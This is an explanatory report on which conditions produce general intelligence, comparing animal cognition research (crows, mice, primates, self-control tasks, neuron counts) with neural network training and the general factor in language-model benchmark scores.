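# Which conditions make learning systems generally intelligent, and what animals can tell us about it

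## What are general cognitive abilities, and which conditions might produce them?

General cognitive abilities help with many different tasks, including ones the learner has not met before. An example is working out what to do when the usual method fails, which helps almost everywhere, whereas a bird's exact memory for where it hid its food serves only one purpose. Biologists look for general abilities in animals, and computer scientists try to build them. Both want to know why some learners develop these abilities while others become very good at one thing.

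Chess programs show that a system can be highly skilled without having broad abilities. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program called AlphaZero only the rules of chess and let it play against itself. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program built around hand-made chess knowledge, and the finished version played Stockfish 100 times without losing. The same method produced superhuman players of Go and of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and each copy specialised in that game. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to be both general and strong, which is a fair description of the method but not of any single copy.

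A specialist can play much worse after even a small change to its game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, which plays ordinary chess at grandmaster strength. Its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a random order and almost everything else stays the same. Lomasov and colleagues attribute this to memorised patterns. As further evidence, they trained simple classifiers to detect familiar chess ideas in the network's internal activity, and accuracy for one idea fell from 84% on ordinary positions to 72% on shuffled ones. This evidence is weaker, because they had only 40 shuffled positions per idea and a classifier fitted to ordinary positions may itself work less well on shuffled ones.

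New Caledonian crows use sticks in the wild to get at food. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018) let eight wild-caught crows push food out of a clear box with a long stick. The researchers then replaced the long sticks with short pieces, some hollow and some solid, each too short to reach the food. Without being shown how, four birds pushed a solid piece into a hollow one and got the food with the joined pole, within about six minutes of handling the parts. All four built poles again when drinking straws and pipe cleaners replaced the original parts. The birds mostly built poles when they were useful, starting with a joined pole in 79% of trials when the food was far away and in 29% when a single piece would do.

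This result is easy to overinterpret. The other four crows kept poking with pieces that were too short. The successful ones belong to a species with an inherited tendency to use sticks, and von Bayern and colleagues call the mental process behind the solution "opaque". According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020), it is still uncertain whether these crows excel at anything beyond tool use. Their planning is also uneven. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) found that some crows, after extensive training, could plan a sequence of tool steps with the later tools out of sight. In the last experiment, three birds mastered one version of the task within 20 trials, but none of them mastered the version with stick and stone swapped in the same number of trials. The crow is a more general learner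 than the chess player, but it is hard to say how much more general.

The crow and the chess program are both learning systems, meaning that their behaviour is shaped by experience. In this report, a learning system is either an animal or a trained neural network. Transfer occurs when learning one task improves performance on a different one. The straw poles are a modest example, because they involved the same trick with different parts. AlphaZero's three players could not show transfer, because each began from scratch.

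Definitions of general intelligence mostly circle the same idea. For animals, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, describe an individual that gains knowledge from its surroundings, uses it in familiar and new situations, and solves new problems. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, speak of using the same core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of tasks. (Psychologists also use a statistic, g, which summarises what people's scores on different tests have in common; the ability is the thing g is supposed to measure.)

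*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that the word "general" is still ambiguous. It can mean that a person already does many everyday things, or that a person could learn to do any given thing. A program that combined a thousand specialist programs could do many tasks but would fail at a task that none of them covered. Nobody fully meets the second standard, since even the best human chess player is poor compared with a machine. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and here it matters most how well a learner copes with tasks outside its past experience.

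Neither animals nor machines are wholly general or wholly specialized in their abilities. Burkart and colleagues cite a digging wasp that measures its hole before placing a larva and prey inside, and must restart the sequence if interrupted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI models that converse in many languages, write code and solve graduate-level science problems, though their performance varies widely from task to task.

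### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a very large formula. Numbers representing a chess position or a stretch of text go in, pass through layers of simple connected units, and come out as an answer. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. Before training, the parameters are usually random and the answers are useless. Training requires examples to learn from, called data, and a number that measures how bad the network's answers are, called the loss. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats with new examples.

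AlphaZero is a convenient case because its loss fits on one line. For a board position, a network with parameters $\theta$ gives a list of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ for the possible moves and a guess $v$ at the final result. A search through possible continuations then produces an improved list of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules fix the true result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The loss is

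$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ grows as the network's prediction of the game's result gets worse. The logarithm term grows when the network rates moves differently from the search, and $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ penalises large parameter values. Silver and colleagues repeated the adjustment 700,000 times with 4,096 positions each time, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. The formula doesn't refer to chess, which is why the method also worked for other games, but it doesn't reward the network for being useful at anything besides the game it is trained on.

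This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. AlphaZero generated its own data by playing, whereas language models mostly begin with pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of existing text, images or audio. With text, the model usually learns to predict what comes next. Reinforcement learning often follows, with rewards for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer verifies as correct.

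A trained language model can also learn a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. For example, if the input lists a few invented words with their meanings and then gives a sentence that uses them, a capable model can often translate the sentence. The model loses the new skill when the examples are no longer in its input.

### Learning in a lifetime and evolution

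Animals get their abilities from learning and evolution, which run at very different speeds. Learning changes an animal's brain within its lifetime, and what it learned is lost when it dies unless others have picked up the behaviour. Evolution by natural selection changes a population over generations, because individuals differ in their genes and the genes of those that leave more offspring become more common.

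Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and so from the slow process of evolution, because animals start life with highly structured brain wiring that lets them learn very fast. The genome is too small to list every connection in that wiring, so it must hold compressed instructions for building it. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) notes that evolution also produced the brain's learning rules and its counterparts to loss functions.

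*Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training a network from scratch may be closer to simulating evolution than to an adult's learning, because an adult learning a new concept already has a brain full of structure, while a network with random parameters has none. The huge number of examples used in training also supports the comparison with evolution.

The training mechanism looks more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, because gradient descent changes the connections of a single network in response to its own errors, while natural selection keeps or discards whole variants. But the likeness is limited, because an algorithm called back-propagation computes the changes to the network, and how a brain could implement it was still an open question in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019).

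Other features of training match neither process well. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy points out that an animal learns continuously, while a language model starts each session from the same fixed weights, though in-context learning partly fills that gap within a session. He gives more importance to the difference in optimization pressure. Animals were shaped by the need to survive, whereas language models are shaped mostly by whether they solve the problem or please the user. Machines also have no genomic bottleneck, because engineers can copy every learned parameter into the next model, while animals can't pass a trained brain on to their offspring.

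*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) simulates artificial networks that first evolve and then learn, in separate stages. Evolution did not visibly change the networks' initial performance, but it made them learn about ten times faster. If something similar holds for animals, it is partly unfair to compare the few examples a young animal needs with the millions an artificial network needs, because some of the network's training does what evolution had already done for the animal before birth.

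### Six candidate conditions

Burkart and colleagues point out that specialised solutions to recurring problems tend to be quick and reliable, whereas general processes may bring less dependable benefits while needing large amounts of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. On that reasoning, specialists should usually outperform generalists, as they do in chess. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) names a version of Stockfish as the strongest chess engine. General ability therefore needs explaining, and most proposed explanations fall into six groups.

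1. Size: a brain with more neurons, or a network with more parameters, has the capacity to become general.
2. Architecture: certain ways of wiring a learner, or certain rules for changing the wiring, produce general ability where others of the same size do not.
3. Training data: a learner becomes general when its experience is so varied that no narrow trick will cover it.
4. Environment and body: a changeable world, and a body that can act on it in many ways, favour flexible learners.
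5. Upbringing: what a learner experiences early in life, and in what order, determines how much of its ability develops.
6. Social life: living with others poses hard problems and also lets a learner pick up solutions it would seldom find alone.

These conditions are not mutually exclusive, and several of them could act either over evolutionary time or within a single lifetime. Social life, for example, might favour larger brains over thousands of generations, or it might let a young ape learn more than it could discover by itself. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other, although people often state both in the same words.

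### Comparing species and running experiments

Unlike machines, animals provide a record of general ability appearing in very different lineages. Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it, as with the wings of birds and bats. If apes and crows evolved flexible problem-solving separately, the conditions they share may have helped produce it, and the conditions they don't share are probably not essential. Two closely related apes that inherited the ability from one ancestor would count as a single case. Burkart and colleagues consider separate origins in birds and mammals possible but not yet demonstrated. Similar behaviour can also come from different mental operations, and von Bayern and colleagues see no reason to assume that apes and crows use the same ones to build compound tools.

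Species differ in many ways at once. A crow and a pigeon differ in brain, diet, length of childhood and social life, so a gap in their test scores fits several of the six conditions equally well. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by comparing close relatives. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* discusses a study that tested whether tool-using birds are better at physical problems than related species that don't use tools. New Caledonian crows outperformed their relatives, but tool-using woodpecker finches did no better than small tree finches. Because the two comparisons gave different results, they are weak evidence that tool use improves physical problem-solving.

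The test itself can also make animals seem to differ in ability. Shevlin and colleagues note that an elephant can grasp an object with its trunk while a fish has only its mouth, and that animals differ in self-control, which almost any task requires. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of dogs, which seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object when it was moved. Later work found that the container used to move it was distracting them.

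An experiment that changes one condition and holds the rest fixed avoids most of this. If two groups of networks start alike and differ only in their training data, the data explain any consistent difference between them. Experimenters can also control the upbringing of young animals to some extent, but they can't rerun the evolution of crows without social life. Such experiments are easier with machines, but the results may not apply to animals. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024) argues that the networks scientists usually compare with animals have no bodies and take in whatever data they are given.

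In a 2017 commentary on Burkart and colleagues' article, the biologist Kay Holekamp and the computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen wrote that a viable theory of general intelligence should account for it in every species known to have it, and should also predict the conditions under which people can develop machines that have it. The first requirement rules out explanations that fit apes but not octopuses. The second means that an explanation of how intelligence evolved must also make predictions that people can test by building machines.

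This standard may be too demanding. If general ability can arise in several ways, no single condition will fit every case, and a condition could fail the test but still be a cause in some lineages. Burkart and colleagues, whose preferred explanation was the target of the commentary, give a partly similar reply. They say that flexible behaviour would benefit many species, and that their theory concerns which of them can sustain it. They also question how well existing tests work across animals as different as octopuses and apes. Without tests that work across such different animals, it is unclear which species a theory has to fit.

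## How is generality measured in animals and in machines?

Researchers measure generality in two main ways. They give a group of subjects many different tests and check whether those that do well on one also do well on the rest, or they give a subject something unfamiliar and measure how well it learns. The first method comes from the study of human intelligence, and much of the work on animals and language models also uses it.

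In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. A correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means two scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 means they have a perfect rising one. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, the pattern is called a positive manifold. Spearman attributed this pattern to a single underlying ability, and psychologists now summarise the pattern with a statistic called g.

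### The first principal component

Suppose a group takes $k$ tests, and researchers rescale the scores so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely scores spread.) The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that has the largest variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Studies of g usually report the share of the total variance that this component, or a similar factor from factor analysis, accounts for. They also report loadings, which show how strongly each test correlates with the component.

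The share is easy to calculate when every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$, at zero or above. No test then deserves more weight than another, so each gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{k}$. The variance of the weighted sum is $1/k$ times the sum of $k$ variances of 1 and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $r$:

$$\frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k} = 1+(k-1)r$$

The tests have a total variance of $k$, so the first component's share is

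$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The table gives this share for three, five and ten tests. The two non-zero correlations are averages researchers found in animals (0.185) and language models (0.82).

| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.185 | r = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 88% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 86% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 84% |

If five tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component still explains 20% of the variance, because each of the five components explains an equal share. A weak average correlation of 0.185 raises that to 35%, not far below the roughly 40% that Burkart and colleagues report for g in people. With only three tests and the same correlation, the share exceeds the human figure. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives "greater than 30%" as the usual mark of g, but five tests would reach 30% with an average correlation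 of only 0.125.

Small samples push the first component's share of the variance up further, because the calculation finds the direction in which these particular subjects differ most, and some of that difference is luck. Parallel analysis checks for this by shuffling each test's scores among the subjects, which destroys any real relationship between tests, and then recalculating the component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this 10,000 times for 19 language models and five tests. His results imply that the first component of the shuffled scores accounted for more than 41% of the variance in one run out of twenty. That figure depends mostly on the numbers of subjects and tests, so it is a rough guide for animals too. A first component of 35% doesn't establish much in a study of fewer than 20 animals on five or six tests, although positive loadings on every test are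 some extra evidence, since chance usually produces a mixture of signs.

### g within a species

Burkart and colleagues make the main case for g in other animals, and their best evidence comes from mice. In the standard set of five tasks, a mouse learns to fear a signal, act to avoid something unpleasant, find its way through a maze, tell odours apart and navigate in a pool of water. One component typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance. It explained 38% in a 2008 study of 241 mice, a sample large enough that chance should have little effect on the result. By the formula, a 38% share across five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.23.

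Not every study of mice has found g. In 2003 Locurto and colleagues found no g in 60 mice, and in 2006 they found it only after removing control measures, such as activity, from the analysis.

A shared component could also arise simply because calm or energetic mice do better at everything. Matzel and colleagues tested this in 2006 by taking 21 further measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip and reactions to stress. General activity, physical ability and direct measures of fear did not explain g, but mice with high g did explore more. In later experiments, drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more without improving their g. Mice with higher g were also better at working out what a new item meant by excluding the familiar ones, and training their working memory raised g. These results are better evidence than any percentage of variance because they connect g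 to abilities outside the tests used to measure it.

Studies of chimpanzees disagree about whether they have a general factor. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks and found no single general factor. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from nearly the same set and found one, which held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Burkart and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to statistical choices. Herrmann and colleagues sorted the tasks into supposed domains before their analysis. Even the 2014 scores seem to lack a general factor after "rotation", an optional step that aligns each component with a few tests and so tends to split a general component. The 2010 analysis also found no general factor in 105 two-year-old children, so its negative result for chimpanzees is little evidence of how they differ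 from people.

Studies of most other species have small samples, typically fewer than 20 animals. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, cites three earlier studies in which 6, 8 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. Flaim (2020) reviewed the sets of tests that researchers have built for animals and called the results inconsistent, but saw some similarities to people. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) chose pigeons partly because researchers often give them tasks similar to those given to people and other primates.

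In the broadest check, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), and Poirier concludes that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. Poirier also warns that methods that reduce many scores to a few components can mislead when researchers misapply them, and that animal research still relies on these methods more than human research does.

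The disagreement between Poirier and Burkart and colleagues is smaller than it looks. The correlation of 0.23 implied by the large mouse study lies inside Poirier's interval, so the same weak correlations can be described as "g explains 38% of the variance" in one article and as weak support for g in another. The average of 0.185 also understates the true correlation if the tests are noisy. For example, if half the variance in each test were measurement error, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.37. Animals' scores are noisy, and in the pheasant study even performance on similar colour tasks was mostly only weakly related. The figures are therefore consistent with either a modest general ability that crude tests partly hide or hardly any general ability. More reliable tests would help to decide between these, but more estimates of the variance g explains would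 not.

### G across species

Burkart and colleagues use G for the corresponding factor across species, with each species treated as one subject. In a 2006 analysis of nine kinds of laboratory problem, Deaner and colleagues found that a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings among 24 groups of primates. Reader and colleagues (2011) collected published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variance, and it correlated with brain size and with the G from the laboratory problems. It is reassuring that such different kinds of data agree.

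These percentages look more impressive than they are when compared with those for g. A first component tends to explain more of the variance when the subjects in a sample differ more, and species ranging from lemurs to great apes differ greatly. A sample of twenty species from one genus would probably give a lower percentage.

G also doesn't imply g. Suppose that individuals' scores on a memory test and a reasoning test are unrelated within each of several species, but that some species do better than others on both. The species averages then correlate strongly, although no species has g. Burkart and colleagues accept that researchers must check for G and g separately. They favour general ability as the explanation of G because G also correlates with self-control across species. They argue that if each species had its own collection of specialised skills, there would be no reason for some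 species to do better on all kinds of tests.

Studies that mix individuals from several species have mostly found neither factor. One such study tested 99 primates from seven species on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues tentatively suggest that individual scores are too noisy and that the species were too close in ability. This explanation would be easier to accept if someone had predicted the result in advance.

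### Why scores might correlate without a general ability

A positive manifold can arise without a single ability that all the tests use. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test uses many small mental processes, none of them general, and that scores correlate because the sets of processes overlap. Suppose there are very many independent, equally important processes, and each test uses a random fifth of them. Any two tests then share about a fifth of their processes, so their scores correlate at about 0.2, which is close to Poirier's average.

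Another possibility is that abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as the individual develops. A better memory might help a young animal learn routes, and knowing more routes might give it more chances to practise remembering. Van der Maas and colleagues modelled this idea mathematically in 2006. Burkart and colleagues point out that it could also explain differences between species, because larger brains take longer to mature and so leave more time for abilities to strengthen one another. If this is right, the correlations between abilities should grow as animals get older, which researchers could test by giving the same tasks at several ages.

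The tests may also be less varied than they look. A set of mazes, for example, will show a common factor for navigation. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, adds that differences in associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another) could affect many tasks that researchers regard as distinct.

According to *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, the g factor describes the population sampled and does not measure how general any one member is. This is the most important objection to using g as a measure of generality. Suppose someone installs the same program for chess, Go and shogi on a hundred computers of different speeds. The faster copies will win more at all three games, and the first component will account for almost all of the variance, yet no copy can do anything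 except play board games. Conversely, a group of equally capable generalists would show no g, because its members would not differ in ability.

Learned specialisms can also hide a general ability. If one ape has spent its life using tools and another has practised something else, each may have acquired its skill through the same broad capacity to learn, but their scores on the two skills won't correlate. Laboratory mice grow up in nearly identical conditions, which avoids this problem and may be one reason g is easier to find in them. Burkart and colleagues recommend testing animals raised in similar conditions and leaving out tasks, such as tool use, where practice makes a large difference.

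In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues' article, the philosophers Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina doubt that general intelligence is a single thing to measure. They cite experiments on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour did not go together with innovation, problem-solving ability or brain size. If the supposed parts of general intelligence can vary independently like this, a single score for a species hides differences that an explanation would need to account for.

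### The general factor in language models

For language models, each model counts as a subject and the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that one factor explained about 66% of the variance in benchmark scores in a sample of 591 models. They preferred to call this factor general achievement, because the scores looked more like accumulated knowledge than reasoning about new problems.

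In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent data. Across 156 models and ten benchmarks, a single factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76. This implies an average correlation between benchmarks above 0.7, several times the average for animals. The researchers call the single factor strong evidence for a general capability, but they also see it as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

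We would expect high correlations between benchmark scores even if the models had no general ability. Krakauer points out that models are not independent draws from a population, since developers design each one to improve on earlier ones. If a sample mixes weak early models with strong later ones, scores on all the benchmarks rise together over time. Models also train on overlapping internet text, so a topic covered in one model's training data is likely to be covered in the others'. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and try to raise their models' scores on them.

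Model size is another possible explanation for the dominant factor in this kind of data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the factor mostly stands in for the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than methods that extract components and relate them to performance. Larger models may still have general ability, since size might be what produces it, but the factor may add little information beyond the number of parameters.

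Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. His data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share fell to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Steady progress therefore explains only part of the general factor. The correction does not remove the effects of shared training text or model size, since large and small models exist at any given date.

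Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and recalculated the component in each, using the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science. The title of his article refers to the result.

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

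Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all followed the same recipe of larger networks and more text, and later diverged by adding long chains of reasoning, tools and specialised training. This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. With three models, the first component always accounts for at least half of the variance, whatever the scores are, and with four it accounts for at least a third. Krakauer himself treats the last figure only as a description, because four models on four tests are too few for a significance test. When he adds models one at a time and keeps the old ones, the first component's share stays above 90% throughout.

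His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, on all five benchmarks with seven models in each period. He shows that both components are stronger than chance would produce, but not that the difference between them is larger than chance would produce. Correlations can also fall when the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before, because as models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and largely noise. Krakauer describes how benchmarks stop distinguishing between models in this way, and some of his had nearly reached that point.

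Krakauer also removes the first component and examines the ten correlations that remain. Seven are negative and the ten average −0.24, from which he concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. The average doesn't support this conclusion, because when five tests load equally on the first component, the remaining correlations must average −0.25 whatever the subjects are like, and his benchmarks load almost equally. The individual correlations are more informative, since competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests two groups of skills underneath the general factor, though 19 models is a small sample for such a conclusion.

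### Measuring how well a learner learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without making a system more intelligent. On this view, a test of generality should measure how well a system learns tasks it could not have prepared for.

Biologists use a similar, simple test called reversal learning. An animal first learns which of two objects hides food, and the experimenter then switches the food to the other. Because every animal must master the first version before the switch, differences in eyesight or handling affect the result less. Reversal learning was more closely related to G than any other laboratory problem that Deaner and colleagues analysed. Burkart and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which researchers train an animal on a problem in one domain and see whether it applies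 the solution in another. If individuals with higher g transferred more, that would be much stronger evidence that g reflects general ability. At the time of their 2017 review, Burkart and colleagues knew of no such study in rodents or primates.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a human test related to reversal learning, for language models. The model must match cards by colour, shape or number. It isn't told which rule applies, only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses, so a model that needs ten guesses gets 0.5, and a rule that it never completes scores zero. Eleven people averaged 0.78. Several of the ten models tested, all released in 2025, reached the human range. When weaker models failed on the picture version, most of their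 errors came after they had found the right rule. They then abandoned it or confused it with one they had ruled out.

The results depend heavily on how the software around the model presents the task. These models keep no memory between turns, so the software has to send them the record of earlier moves each time. In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the software supplemented the picture of the boxes with a written description that contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied widely even between identical runs, averaging 0.41 over three runs of an easy picture version with a standard deviation of 0.38. On written pattern puzzles, Grok 4 Fast got 69% right when choosing from eight answers and 56% when it had to write its own, while GPT-5 improved from 54% to 61%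 with the same change. Four models did better on the multiple-choice version with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Scores like these measure a model together with its software, and a different software setup could change which model looks more general. Apparatus can affect animals' scores in a similar way. Many memory tests let a monkey choose between two places, and Burkart and colleagues note that some monkeys are content to guess, since a guess is right half the time. Adding more places gives these monkeys a reason to remember, because guesses are then right less often.

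Tests of learning may also overlap with the general factor more than their designers hope. Across the ten models, the average score on Haznitrama and colleagues' tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on ordinary benchmarks. The picture puzzles were an exception, correlating at 0.09 with the ordinary benchmarks but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning based on Chollet's ideas. The 0.87 correlation is based on only six models, so more data are needed before it can count as evidence of a separate ability.

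It is also hard to be sure that a task is new to a language model. Psychologists have published work on the card-sorting test since the 1940s, and the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Those descriptions can't show which rule applies at a given moment, so a model still has to learn that during the test. But if it has already learned from them that the rule will change, it has less to discover than an animal facing its first reversal.

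## Does a bigger brain or a bigger model become more general?

Primate species that do well on many kinds of problem tend to have large brains, so size is usually the first explanation people consider. Size is also the easiest condition to change in a machine, and biologists have bred fish for larger brains.

### Brain volume and self-control

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014), the largest comparison of this kind, tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. Both tasks test whether an animal can hold back an obvious but useless movement. This is only one part of general ability, but an animal that keeps repeating the obvious movement is unlikely to find something better.

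In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube. A response is correct if the animal goes to an open end and wrong if it bumps into the wall in front of the food. Each animal had ten trials. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food several times under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It passes if it searches B first. Each animal had only one trial.

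Absolute brain volume predicted success better than any other factor examined, and great apes did best. Brain volume relative to body size did not significantly predict success across the whole sample, but it did among primates.

The sample contained 23 primate species, six other mammals and seven birds. According to a 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, monkeys and apes were the only group to score above chance on the A-not-B task, and brain size predicted scores only among them. But on the cylinder task, MacLean and colleagues found a significant relationship with brain size outside the primates too. The A-not-B comparison also included only three bird species and one rodent, too few to support a firm conclusion about either group. A bigger problem for brain volume as a predictor is that the five Asian elephants in the original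 study averaged zero, despite having far larger brains than any ape.

Crows are the best-known exception. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*). Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) tested great tits, which weigh about 18 grams (*High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*). The table lists some of the scores alongside brain volume.

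| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct on cylinder task |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Song sparrow | 1.06 | 27% |
| Zebra finch | 0.44 | 52% |
| Great tit | 0.44 (telencephalon only) | 80% |

Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, although their brains are about 94 times smaller. But among the ten bird species that Kabadayi and colleagues analysed, brain volume did predict scores, and it did so better than relative brain size. In *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) concludes that brain size influences performance within a group of related animals but can't explain the differences between groups.

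The match between crows and apes is less exact than the scores suggest. Ravens and chimpanzees both got everything right, so the task can't show which of them would cope better with something harder. Apes also find some tests of the same supposed ability very difficult, such as the swing door task, where food falls out of reach if the animal pushes the door in front of it. Great apes succeed at this only about 24% of the time.

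Isaksson and colleagues describe the great tit's brain as 0.1% of the volume of a chimpanzee's. That figure is somewhat low, because it compares the telencephalon, the largest part of the bird's brain, with the whole space inside the ape's skull, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. A more serious problem is that the 80% success rate may reflect how quickly great tits learn about tubes more than their self-control. It comes from 11 birds that had lived with a transparent cylinder in their cage for a few days. Another 22 birds, half of which had lived with a flat transparent wall, averaged 61%. Only three of the 11 experienced birds succeeded on their first trial, and the others needed one or two more. A bird that fails twice and then always succeeds scores 80%.

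A few days with a tube in the cage therefore made a difference of almost 19 percentage points, about the gap between a macaque and a chimpanzee. The crows had grown up around transparent objects. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning what a transparent wall is.

Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that few researchers had checked whether such tests measure inhibition at all. Results from different tests often disagree. Across species, scores on MacLean's two tasks correlated strongly, but a later analysis of the individual animals found no correlation, which was likely because a single pass-or-fail trial is such a noisy measure. An animal's score on the same test can also change over time. Australian magpies' scores on the cylinder task were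 consistent from youth to adulthood, but North Island robins' scores were not consistent over a year. Loyant and colleagues leave open whether inhibition is one ability or several, because results from unreliable tests would disagree even if it were one.

These doubts about the cylinder task matter less because there is other evidence of general ability in crows. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* gave eight hand-raised ravens a set of tests designed for primates, covering quantities, causes, space and communication. Apart from the spatial tests, the ravens scored about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans. Whatever the cylinder task measures, brain volume is not a good guide to general ability across distantly related groups.

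### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has long argued for counting neurons rather than measuring brain volume, because neurons do the processing and brains of equal size can contain very different numbers of them. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as the human cortex.

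Counting neurons used to be slow and unreliable. Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method in which researchers break brain tissue down into a liquid full of loose cell nuclei and estimate the total by counting small samples. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues used it on 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). The brains of parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. (The *NSF Workshop Report* on intelligent behaviour explains that a bird's pallium has clusters of cells where a mammal's cortex has layers.) Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) gives the example of a macaw, whose walnut-sized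 brain has more forebrain neurons than a macaque's lemon-sized one.

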